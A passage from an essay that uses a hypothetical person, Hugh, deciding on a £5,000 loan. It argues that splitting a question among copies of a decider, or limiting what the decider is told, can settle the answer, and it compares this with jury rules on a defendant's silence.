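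Dividing the question can also decide the answer. Suppose one copy of Hugh judges that his brother will probably repay, another that Hugh can't comfortably spare the money, and a third that he owes his brother a favour. Hugh refuses if lending requires a yes from every copy, but sends the £5,000 if a majority is enough. None of the copies can say which rule is right, because none has seen the whole problem. Whoever wrote the rule has decided how much the favour should count against the risk, which is the hardest part of Hugh's question.

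Courts, too, deliberately keep some things from the people who decide. Mitchell points out that an American jury may never hear from the defendant, who is often the best source on what happened, and that the prosecutor may not comment on the defendant's silence. These rules exist to protect people from the power of the state, and a system designed only to find the truth wouldn't have them.

But rules like these don't fully control what jurors infer from a gap. According to Diamond and Zeisel, American jurors aren't allowed to draw conclusions from a defendant's silence, but nobody has found an effective way to stop them. Hugh might react to a limit in the same way. If he knows that Arthur may send him only two sentences about his brother, he will probably wonder what the third would have been.
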